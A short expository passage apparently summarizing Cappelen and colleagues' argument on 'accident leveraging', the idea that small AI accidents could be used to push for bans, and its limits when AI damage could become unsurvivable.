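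Their later paper reaches a milder conclusion than *A Climb to Armageddon?*. They say that preventing accidents may have a hidden downside, which does not mean people should let any particular accident happen. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means being ready to push for a ban when an accident or near-accident occurs. In their reply to critics, they stress that this is not an argument for causing accidents.

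If any failure would kill everyone, the argument would fail for a different reason. A safety measure that delayed the first failure from year 5 to year 50 would give people another 45 years of life. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause that much damage. The argument is therefore most convincing while AI can cause disasters that people would survive and learn from, but might soon cause one that they would not survive.
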